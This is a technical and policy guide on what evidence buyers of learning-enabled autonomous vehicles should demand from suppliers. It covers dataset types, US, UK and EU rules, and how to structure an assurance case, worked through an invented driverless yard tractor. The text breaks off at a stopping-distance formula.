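# Buying learning-enabled autonomous systems: what evidence to require and how to judge a supplier's assurance case

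## What a buyer of a learning-enabled system has to find out

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or robot that chooses some of its own actions and has at least one part that engineers trained on data instead of programming by hand. Armed forces, government departments and companies buy these systems, usually from a firm that built them partly from other firms' components. Before accepting one, the buyer has to decide whether to believe the supplier's claim that it is safe. The supplier may present this claim in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated setting. The buyer weighs that argument during the acquisition phase, which runs from the written requirement to acceptance.

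In an invented example, a freight yard wants driverless tractors to move trailers between its gate and its loading docks. The supplier builds the tractors but buys the detector that spots people in the camera images. A sub-supplier trained that detector on images it keeps private. The supplier claims that the detector misses at most one person in every 1,000 encounters, and the yard expects about 50 encounters a day between tractors and people. Buyers often have to judge a machine like this without seeing the data used to train it.

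### Why the usual acceptance evidence falls short

The person detector is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules. The developer chooses a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training program adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the errors. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

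A buyer of ordinary software would start with the specification. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers have specified each component completely and can check every refinement against that specification. Nobody can specify completely what a person looks like to a camera, so developers rely largely on training data instead. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements. A set of cat pictures, for example, partly defines what counts as a cat. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." A specification covers every case of a kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set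 lists some cases and leaves the rest to the learning algorithm.

A developer can recover some of the loss. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the developer can still state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians", trace it to the hazards, write detailed requirements for the data, and check the data against them. The hypothetical yard could ask for these data requirements and check whether they cover crouching people, rain and high-visibility clothing, but the supplier may never have written them. Six practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) described a lack of requirements for the variety of the data and of criteria for when a dataset is complete.

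Code review helps even less. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that the exact patterns a model uses depend on its training data as well as its design objectives and code, which can make it impossible to evaluate the algorithm directly. Its example is a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it registers a certain shade of red, even when there is no stop sign. No reviewer would find that rule in the source code. Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a flawed configuration file brought down 8.5 million Windows machines. The company's first analysis amounted to saying that it had validated the code months before and had only released data.

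The remaining measure is coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. It is nearly useless for a neural network, the layered kind of model behind most image recognition. As *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out, a single pass through the model will probably run every line, so one photograph could bring the yard's detector close to full coverage. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. Preliminary experiments cited in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) found no significant correlation between such measures and a model's performance or its resistance to attack. A test set may also activate most of the network only because it has the same biases as the training set.

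Researchers are still looking for a better measure. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight design requirements for coverage measures and found that only one, NLC, met them all. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC is not a coverage criterion because its values have no upper bound. A buyer learns very little from a supplier's report of 100 per cent coverage of either kind.

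### Four kinds of data

If the data takes the place of the specification, the buyer needs to know which data a result comes from. The definitions here follow the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

| Dataset | Content and use | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples, real or synthetic, from which the model learns | Developer |
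| Validation | Drawn from the same population as the training data; the developer uses it to check progress and tune the training settings | Developer |
| Test | Possibly from the same population again; measures the model once learning is complete | Developer and testers |
| Independent test | Shares no item with the other three; represents real use and includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs | Buyer or its agent, never the developer |

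A good validation score shows that development is progressing. Developers commonly split the training and validation data into several parts, train on all but one, check the model on the part left out, and repeat with a different part left out each time. Once they have settled on a design, they usually train it a final time on all the parts, so the finished model has learned from the validation data too.

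The test score means more than the training score, but the developer has seen the test data, and Dstl warns that developers may be tempted to improve performance on one particular test set at the expense of performance in use. Test images may also come from the same cameras and places as the training images. If neither set shows a worker kneeling beside a trailer wheel, missing such workers will not lower the detector's score. Independent data avoids both problems, provided it is relevant. Dstl compares this to setting an exam, where students should not be given the answers with the paper and a student of French should not be tested on the history of art.

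### What is left to do once the system exists

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts research on assurance by when in a system's life each technique is useful. It uses the V-model, the standard engineering diagram that runs down from requirements to design and back up through integration and testing.

Ellis and colleagues assign to development the methods that make a model safer while it learns: human feedback, estimates of the model's own uncertainty, heavier penalties for more serious errors, and mathematical proof of properties. They use acquisition to mean test and evaluation of a system or component that somebody has already built, using standards, software testing, automatic generation of test cases, and performance metrics. Sustainment covers the system in service, with monitors that detect violations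 and techniques that keep it running after faults. The boundaries between these stages are loose, and they note, for instance, that some formal verification may suit acquisition better than development.

Under the scheme, it is too late for the invented yard to change how the sub-supplier trained the detector, but the yard can still measure the performance of what the supplier offers and look for conditions in which it fails. Exhaustive testing is impossible, since a colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels can take 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536 different values. Automatic test generation instead uses an optimisation program that scores the system on one scenario after another and searches for the boundary where performance breaks down. Some of these methods need only the system's inputs and outputs, so a buyer who cannot inspect its internals can still use them.

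Ellis and colleagues conclude that most research has gone into development, and that buyers and operators need more methods than they have. Their evidence is thin. It consists of the number of references in each section of their paper, with 26 for development, 24 for acquisition and 10 for sustainment. Eight of the acquisition references are standards, and excluding them leaves 16 works on testing and measuring, which strengthens the case for a shortage at acquisition. But the counts come from one short survey that Ellis and colleagues call preliminary, and it covers work only up to 2022.

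A buyer can have plenty of test results and still have no agreed standard for judging whether they are sufficient. In 2021 Dstl called the question of how much assurance is enough for a given risk "as yet, an unanswered question". Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that the US Army, Navy and Air Force each still set their own thresholds for sufficient evidence in an assurance case, including sample sizes and valid statistical methods. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not even have to review the Air Force's assurance case before using the model on ship turbines.

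### Fit for whose use?

Developers, regulators and buyers may all look at the same test report but want different things from it. The developer asks whether the system conforms to its specification. Engineers call this verification, and Dstl puts it as "did we build the thing right?" Validation, which here has nothing to do with validation data, means checking whether the developer built the right thing for the user. Shaw distinguishes the machine, where engineers check a system against its specification, from the world, where the only test is fitness for purpose. The hard step between them is writing a specification that faithfully captures the real need, because much of that need is knowledge that nobody wrote down. Yard staff may know that drivers cut behind parked trailers at shift change, but the supplier's requirements document probably does not mention it.

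A regulator sets limits that apply to every operator. In civil aviation, official guidance ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Such a limit protects the public, and a buyer should want it met, but meeting it does not show that the system suits the buyer's site. A system designed for American interstates, to use Dstl's example, may do badly on British country roads even if it meets its specification and has the required approvals.

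A buyer has to find out whether the system is safe and useful in the buyer's own operating domain, meaning the place, weather, light, speed and traffic in which it will work. The US military's manual requires testers to answer a version of this question when they determine "operational effectiveness" and "suitability". Neither the developer nor the regulator has to answer it for the buyer's domain.

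### What the supplier knows and the buyer does not

The people best placed to answer a buyer's questions work for the supplier, or for the supplier's supplier. They know what is in the training data, which training runs failed, and which versions they discarded. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, a buyer should want this history because it can indicate how the system will behave in untested conditions, which may reduce the testing needed, and how much its behaviour may change with later upgrades.

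Discarded versions also matter because choosing the best of several trial results can make a detector look better than it is. To stay with invented figures, if the sub-supplier trained five versions that each really miss two people in 1,000, and ran a separate trial of 1,000 encounters for each, any one version would have about a 41 per cent chance of missing at most one person in its trial. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 93 per cent. The sub-supplier could then report that version's score truthfully and use it to support a claim of one miss in 1,000, although the detector really misses people twice as often. The buyer can't detect this from the winning score alone, but a buyer who knows there were five trials can discount the score or test the chosen version again on fresh data.

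Suppliers have reasons to keep such things to themselves, because training data and methods are costly to produce and may be a firm's main advantage over its competitors. The Department of Defense tells its evaluators to expect vendors to call key data proprietary and refuse to share it. In some purchases the government cannot query the model separately and has to judge it by the behaviour of the whole machine. The yard is one step further removed, because its contract is with the tractor's supplier, who may not have seen the training images either.

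### From a detector's miss rate to a safe tractor

Even if the yard could confirm the claimed figure, one miss in 1,000 at 50 encounters a day would allow the camera to miss a person every 20 days on average, or about 18 times a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on factors the figure doesn't include: how fast the tractor is moving, how quickly it stops, whether a second sensor detects the person, and whether the person has time to step aside.

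A component can have a much higher error rate than the system that contains it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the sign detector to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations, but the neural network inside it may miss the sign in one image out of ten. The detector examines twelve images in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six, so it fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000 by the binomial formula, a quarter of the limit.

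That result depends mostly on the misses being independent from one image to the next. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next eleven. In the extreme case, where all twelve images succeed or fail together, the detector misses one sign in ten. The network's miss rate is the same whether the images fail independently or all together, but the failure rate of the component built around it differs by a factor of 2,000.

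The yard should therefore ask what the supplier counts as an encounter. One miss per 1,000 camera images is a very different claim from one miss per 1,000 complete approaches to a person. The yard should also ask what mix of conditions the average covers. Suppose a tenth of the supplier's test encounters were at night, and the detector missed one person in every 100 of those and nobody by day. The average would be one miss per 1,000 encounters, as claimed. A yard with 60 per cent of its encounters at night would get six misses per 1,000 from the same detector, or one about every three days.

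## What government rules and industry standards tell buyers to demand

A buyer who wants training records or independent test results is in a stronger negotiating position if a rule already requires them. Most such rules bind the buyer's own staff rather than suppliers, so the staff have to write the requirement into a contract. The most detailed rules come from the American and British defence ministries. They do not bind the freight yard in the invented example, but the yard could copy their requirements.

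### The Pentagon's testing manual

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, gives the fullest list of demands. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department acquires by any route. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, such as images with the people marked.

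The manual does not cover reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) or other advanced techniques. The department plans to add them once test procedures for them mature. For a military version of the yard's tractor, the manual would cover the person detector, but not steering trained by reinforcement learning or a language model that takes spoken orders.

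Most of the duties fall on the program manager, who runs the purchase. This official must ensure that the operational testers have access to the training data, its metadata (the records that describe each item) and the model's technical specifications. Another provision adds the trained models and the data rights the testers need to evaluate performance. The program manager and the test organisations must also appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data, and the testers must hold back the data meant for independent tests.

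The manual suggests judging a test partly by how much the test data differs from the training data. Testers who have never seen the training data cannot calculate this difference, so they cannot rule out that the two sets are too similar for a good score to mean much. Test plans must also describe how the datasets relate, for instance where each came from and which operating conditions it covers. The manual expects the independent test set to grow over time.

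The test strategy must include two short standard documents. A data card describes a dataset: its sources, how people collected and labelled it, its intended use, and the decisions that affect the model's performance. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, its measured performance under various conditions, and how the developer measured it. Both are summaries, so a buyer needs some access to the underlying data and test records to check them.

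The manual is softer on contracts. Test organisations "will work with the program manager to inform" contracts on a list of subjects, which include access to:

- the developer's computing environment and its system for tracking versions;
- the training and validation datasets;
- the models, with their architecture and trained parameters;
- the training methods, including how the developer chose the settings, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own results;
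- documents on system safety assurance.

This lets testers influence the contract but does not require the contract to include these terms. The program manager must still provide access to the training data, and can do so only if the supplier agrees. An assurance case could count as one of the listed safety documents, but it is not required.

The manual still appears to be in force. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, shows no amendments to it, and the latest change on that list dates from 10 July 2026. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) A May 2025 directive reorganised the office that issued the manual, to reduce bureaucratic friction and concentrate testing on what the law requires (Jones, 2025, *After DOT&E*).

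### A guidebook that recommends assurance cases

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. It states that it "is not a directive", but it recommends that programs organise their test results into an assurance case. An assurance case breaks a main claim, such as that the system is safe, into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The case should also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and answer each one. For learned components, the guidebook points to AMLAS, a method from the University of York.

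The guidebook advises building the assurance case alongside the system, so that a weakness in the argument can still lead to a change in the design. A buyer who first sees the case at delivery loses that benefit, as the yard would if it bought a finished tractor.

A chart in the guidebook matches test methods to 15 difficulties of testing autonomous systems. It lists assurance cases as helping with 13 of them, all except poor requirements and missing test infrastructure. Those exceptions are plausible because an assurance case can only support claims that someone has written down, and it can't provide a test range.

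One of the 13 is the black-box component, whose reasoning nobody can read from its code. According to the guidebook, a learned component's performance is never guaranteed, because its training data was finite and future conditions are uncertain. Testers can measure only statistically, and with a great many tests, whether the data represented the real task and whether the engineers chose a suitable model. By the guidebook's estimate, weather, terrain, traffic and other factors could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Large hand-written programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse.

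A good assurance case shows a reviewer which conditions the tests covered and which they left out. It adds no knowledge of the component, and the reviewer still has to decide how much testing is sufficient. The guidebook's claim that an assurance case ensures "sufficient testing" of opaque components despite the limited insight into them is therefore too generous.

The guidebook lists three drawbacks of assurance cases. A full case takes a lot of time and money. For a complex system, it can become intricate and hard to manage. It can also be difficult to work out how much confidence the whole case deserves when parts of it rest on uncertain evidence or personal judgement. The third drawback matters most to a buyer, who has to use the case to decide whether to accept or reject the system. Courtney found that the American services do not share a threshold for that decision.

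### Congress orders a common framework

Congress has told the department to write a common standard. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires a team drawn from across the department to develop one framework for assessing AI models. The law sets these dates:

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary of Defense sets up the team |
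| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary names lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary completes an assessment of every major AI system |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes, after a successor takes over its duties |

The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules on how developers document their work. It must also let the department rely on assessments by other federal agencies. The section mentions neither assurance cases nor access to training data, though the team could add both.

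Many autonomous vehicles may fall outside the compulsory assessment. Under the law, an AI system is major only if it both has at least 500 users in the department each year and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot for headquarters staff could easily reach 500 users, but a robot truck with a crew of six might not, even though it could hurt somebody. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating any model the department considers using in future, and those could cover the truck.

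Other sections of the same act give buyers reason to ask where a component came from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 bars the department from acquiring AI from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the Secretary grants a waiver. Section 1512 requires a security policy that addresses data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. A program manager would struggle to apply either rule to a purchased detector without knowing who trained it and on what data.

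### The dispute over speed

Three weeks after Congress acted, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that takes the opposite approach. The Secretary's memorandum of 9 January 2026 lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum also calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Secretary Hegseth later described barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

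One argument for speed is that if military AI is a race, fielding a system late is a disadvantage even if it is better tested. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Commercial models also improve so quickly that a model may be out of date by the time a long test ends in approval. The memorandum proposes to learn from use instead, by giving systems to operators, collecting their reactions within days and sending out improvements. The testers' own guidebook supports part of this argument, warning that outdated or overly burdensome testing can add cost and delay to useful systems, and that commanders may fail to use a system in situations where it would have worked.

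One argument for requiring evidence is that it speeds adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, argues that the department has to develop AI responsibly if troops are to adopt it quickly and with confidence. In a separate review of weapon testing, GAO recommended involving testers in planning a purchase, testing in repeated rounds and consulting users throughout. Much of this would also suit people who want faster adoption. The department accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

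The department is also short of oversight staff. It reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts that month. Those staff do not test each system themselves, but with so few of them the department is poorly placed to notice when a program has skipped a step.

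Which side has the better argument depends largely on the system. Someone who gets a bad summary from an office assistant can often spot the mistake and ignore it. An autonomous vehicle acts before anyone has checked its decision, which, according to the guidebook, shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Quick feedback from the field also reveals common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If the invented yard's detector missed two people in 1,000, twice the claimed rate, it would still have about an even chance of getting through a week of 350 encounters without a miss. A good first week is therefore weak evidence that a machine capable of killing someone is safe, and the memorandum offers no substitute for the tests it would shorten.

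One of its orders does help testers by requiring program managers to insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for a third party to connect new components without the main contractor's help. If a buyer can disconnect a detector from the rest of the vehicle, it can probably also feed the detector its own images and record the results.

The board could presumably waive the requirements for data cards and trusted agents, because they are the department's own rules, but it cannot waive section 1533, which is statute. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has to set up the board, also heads the organisation that published the guidebook on assurance cases.

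Congress may go further with two Senate bills, neither of which is binding unless it becomes law. *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 8 June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The other, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

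### What Britain asks of suppliers

The British rules cover bought-in AI in more detail. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive to the ministry's staff. Its first part uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for good practice. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to develop its own way to fill the gap.

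The ministry's teams must require several things of suppliers:

- For a safety-related use, the supplier has to show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety argument.
- A supplier that relies on other firms' software, tools or data has to develop "compelling arguments" for why they do not undermine confidence in the result.
- Somebody has to assure and document where all the training and test data came from, including data from third parties.

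The rule on other firms' software fits the yard's situation because the tractor's detector comes from a sub-supplier. Under a contract on British defence terms, the tractor's supplier would have to justify its trust in the detector, and the yard would not have to pursue the sub-supplier. But the supplier could offer an argument without handing over any data. The directive lists access to data and algorithms only among the things that contracts "should" consider, so a British team can comply without seeing the training images.

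JSP 936 also requires separate training, test and verification data, but these terms can confuse buyers who also read American documents. In British usage, the development team holds the "test data" and uses it to judge when the model has trained enough. A separate team receives the "verification data", which is the closest equivalent to the American independent test set, though the British data rules don't explicitly ban showing it to the developer.

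When the ministry buys a vehicle from the civilian market, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers expected, and test the AI for any loss of performance. It must also include any AI-specific safety risks in the wider safety case. The supplier may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. For the yard, that would mean comparing the tractor with human drivers, which requires a reliable record of how often those drivers have hit or nearly hit someone.

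The directive's covering note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. But staff must not adopt AI at all where weaknesses in its assurance leave too much risk. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026.

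Parliament has asked whether private contracts need more duties of transparency, testing and accountability. In *Defence*, a written answer of 17 October, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) replied that JSP 936 already holds acquired systems to the same standards and level of assurance as the ministry's own. Pollard announced no new contractual duties, but said the ministry would use Britain's market in third-party assurance, in which firms check AI systems for others.

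Guidance for aircraft is more specific. The Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025) covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It advises early adopters to use supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets and then freeze the model so it no longer learns in service. Designers should also limit how much depends on the AI, for example by adding a conventionally programmed monitor that keeps the whole system within safe bounds. The aircraft's safety case should include the AI's risks and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them.

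According to the notice, more tests cannot make up for missing training records. Testing an AI component in every foreseeable condition is infeasible and "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance", which is evidence about how the developer built the component. A buyer with black-box access, who can only supply inputs and see outputs, cannot produce that evidence, so it has to come from the supplier or somebody the supplier lets in.

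Britain's Defence AI Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence, opened its AI Model Arena in March 2026 as a secure platform on which suppliers can test models against defence tasks. In *AI in defence*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects the platform to produce earlier evidence on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Tests on the platform cannot show what happens after a buyer connects the model to other systems. In the firm's fictional example, analysts use a tool to sort sensor data. A contractor then feeds the tool's output into a second system, and that output ends up supporting a decision about where to send a drone.

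The Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, with templates for suppliers' documents. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook calls for a system card as well as model and data cards, because a model card alone reveals too little about the risks of the system around the model.

### Civil rules and industry standards

American civilian agencies follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-22 covers the purchase of AI and M-25-21 its use, and neither applies to national security systems. Agencies must test high-impact AI, the kind that can significantly affect people's rights or safety, before they deploy it. If they cannot see the code, the model or the training data, they must test another way, for example by querying the system or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back. Giving the vendor the data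 means it can no longer serve as an independent test set. The civilian rule allows for the possibility that agencies may not get access, which the Pentagon tells officials in its manual to obtain.

Industry standards bind a supplier only if a law or contract adopts them. The standard that deals most directly with assurance cases is UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and lists the subjects the case must address, but lets the developer choose the design, tests and pass criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which is hard to apply to learned components because it relies on complete specifications. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument that the AI is safe enough and for control over the data throughout development. The buyer of a yard tractor could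 cite either UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800, even if the vehicle never uses a public road.

IEEE 3119, published in 2025, sets out a process for public bodies that buy AI. The buyer defines the problem, evaluates the vendor and its product, negotiates the contract, and then monitors performance. The standard can help a buyer ask questions in the right order, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough to accept a vehicle.

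The European Union's AI Act is law, but it exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sells the same tractor to armies and to commercial ports cannot rely on the exemption for its civilian sales. For high-risk systems, the Act requires technical documentation and gives market regulators the right to access the training, validation and test data. Buyers have no such right under the Act, but they must receive instructions for use that include information about those datasets where appropriate.

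The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. Under the original text, the rules for most high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check the current consolidated text before relying on a date in a contract.

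### Which instruments require what

| Instrument | Force | Assurance case | Access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Binds the department's staff | Not required; testers seek safety documents through the contract | Required for operational testers |
| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice only | Recommended | Not required; warns that vendors may refuse |
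| Section 1533 (U.S. Congress) | Statute; binds the department | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; framework must cover documentation |
| January 2026 memorandum (Department of War) | Binds the department's staff | Not mentioned | Not required from suppliers; orders documented interfaces |
| JSP 936 Part 1 (Ministry of Defence) | Binds the ministry's staff, with room to adapt | AI safety risks must go into the wider safety case | Contracts should consider it; records of origin are compulsory |
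| Military Aviation Authority notice | Guidance | AI risks should go into the aircraft's safety case | Not required; expects evidence about development |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Bind US civilian agencies | Not required | Not required; other test methods allowed |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Required | No general right for buyers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Safety argument for the AI required | No general right for buyers |
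| IEEE 3119 | Voluntary | Not required | For the buyer to negotiate |
| EU AI Act | Law, with a defence exemption | Not required; technical documentation instead | For regulators; buyers receive information only |

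## How an assurance case is built

An assurance case must include an argument that connects each test report to a claim about the machine. A buyer who asks for an assurance case may receive only the reports, without that argument.

### The parts of a case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define most of the parts of an assurance case in a set of argument templates they wrote at Adelard, a safety consultancy, for Dstl. The examples here use the invented yard tractor.

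- A claim asserts that the system, or a part of it, has some property, for instance that the tractor can stop within 4 metres.
- A sub-claim is a claim that supports a larger one.
- Evidence is factual material that supports a claim directly, such as a brake-test report.
- The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence or sub-claims to the claim above them.
- Context defines the terms of a claim and the setting it applies to, such as a paved yard in dry or wet weather.
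- An assumption is a claim that the supplier asserts without support, perhaps that the yard will service the brakes on schedule.
- A defeater, or reason for doubt, can be rebutting or undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false, such as a video of the tractor rolling 6 metres before it stops. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim: perhaps the testers never braked with a loaded trailer.

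*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a six-step method for developing a vague claim such as "the tractor is safe": state the claim, define its basis, choose a line of argument, state the basis for that choice, work out the argument, and only then identify the evidence. A supplier who starts with existing reports will tend to write claims that those reports can support, leaving the buyer to notice what is missing.

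### Two ways to draw the argument

Suppliers usually draw the argument in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s, and Adelard's templates use CAE.

| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE, as Adelard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Argument | Strategy | Argument |
| Evidence | Solution, which refers to a report | Evidence |
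| Context | Has its own symbol | Goes into the claim or the accompanying text |
| Assumption | Has its own symbol | A claim with nothing beneath it |
| Reason why a step is valid | Justification | Side claim |
| Defeater | A goal or solution that challenges another element | Has its own symbol |

GSN is good at showing a claim's context and the supplier's assumptions. *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual from the software maker Astah, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so a reviewer can quickly find the declared assumptions. Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) added support for counter-arguments. According to an online reference from fortiss, a defeater can now challenge any element of the diagram, including an assumption or a piece of context.

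CAE is better at showing why one step follows from another. In Adelard's version, each step is one of five standard types: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, calculating or proving a value, attaching evidence, or replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. A side claim explains why the step is valid.

Buyers should watch for evidence from one setting being substituted for evidence from another. If the tractor's supplier offers test results from a port instead of the yard, the side claim has to be that the two sites are alike in every way that matters, and the supplier has to support it. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their own diagrams to save space, but they expect a real case to include and justify them. They also warn that "a case is far more than the graphical presentation". A buyer can accept either notation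 if the supplier also explains the reasoning in ordinary prose.

### The top of the tractor's case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same top claim for every military AI system, that within its defined scope it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle." This claim covers usefulness as well as safety. A tractor that never left its parking space would satisfy most safety claims but fail this one. A safety case covers only the risks, so the yard would have to judge the tractor's usefulness separately.

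Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues leave that to each organisation. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), likewise assumes that a definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. It cites a British consultation on self-driving cars to show how hard it is to find one. The Law Commission asked whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

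Suppose the invented yard decides that its tractors may hit a person at most once in 50 years. The top of the case could then look like this:

- Top claim: The tractors are acceptably safe when they move trailers between the gate and the loading docks.
  - Context (operating domain): a fenced, paved yard, by day and night, on dry or wet ground, with people and other vehicles about, but without snow, ice or fog.
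  - Context (risk criterion): the tractors hit a person at most once in 50 years, and the yard's managers have accepted the remaining risk from every other hazard.
  - Assumption: tractors and people meet no more than 50 times a day.
  - Sub-claim 1: The tractors hit a person on foot at most once in 50 years.
    - 1.1: A tractor never exceeds 10 km/h and can always stop within 6 metres.
    - 1.2: The person detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters. (The detector's own argument attaches here.)
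    - 1.3: A separate obstacle sensor misses at most one in 1,000 of the people whom the detector has missed.
  - Sub-claim 2: The risk of hitting a vehicle or a dock is acceptable.
  - Sub-claim 3: The risk from sudden, needless stops is acceptable.
  - Sub-claim 4: A tractor that meets snow, ice or fog, or strays from the yard, comes to a safe stop.

Sub-claim 3 comes from the way Hawkins and colleagues search for hazards. At each point where the machine has to choose an action, they compare what is there with what the machine detects, then consider each action it could take. A robot may drive into a person it fails to detect, and a car may brake for a cyclist who isn't there and be hit from behind. A supplier's report is therefore incomplete if it covers missed people but not false alarms.

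Sub-claim 4 comes from their requirement that a case also cover operation outside the intended domain. Their example is a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow. The yard should ask how a tractor would recognise ice. If no sensor detects ice, the supplier may need to use a proxy such as air temperature, and have the tractor stop whenever it falls below 3°C.

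### How speed, brakes and a second sensor help the detector

The yard allows one collision in 50 years, and 50 encounters a day add up to 912,500 in that time. If the detector were the only protection and every miss led to a collision, it could miss only one person in 912,500, but the supplier claims a miss rate of one in 1,000.

The obstacle sensor, a laser scanner in the bumper, stops the tractor for anything solid within 6 metres. Over 50 years, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 would miss about 912 people. If the scanner misses one in 1,000 of those, the expected number of collisions is about 0.9, just inside the limit. With the scanner, the detector's miss rate can therefore be 1,000 times higher than it could be without it.

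This works only if the tractor can stop within the scanner's range. Its stopping distance is the distance it travels before the brakes act, plus the distance it needs to brake:

d = vt + v² / 2a

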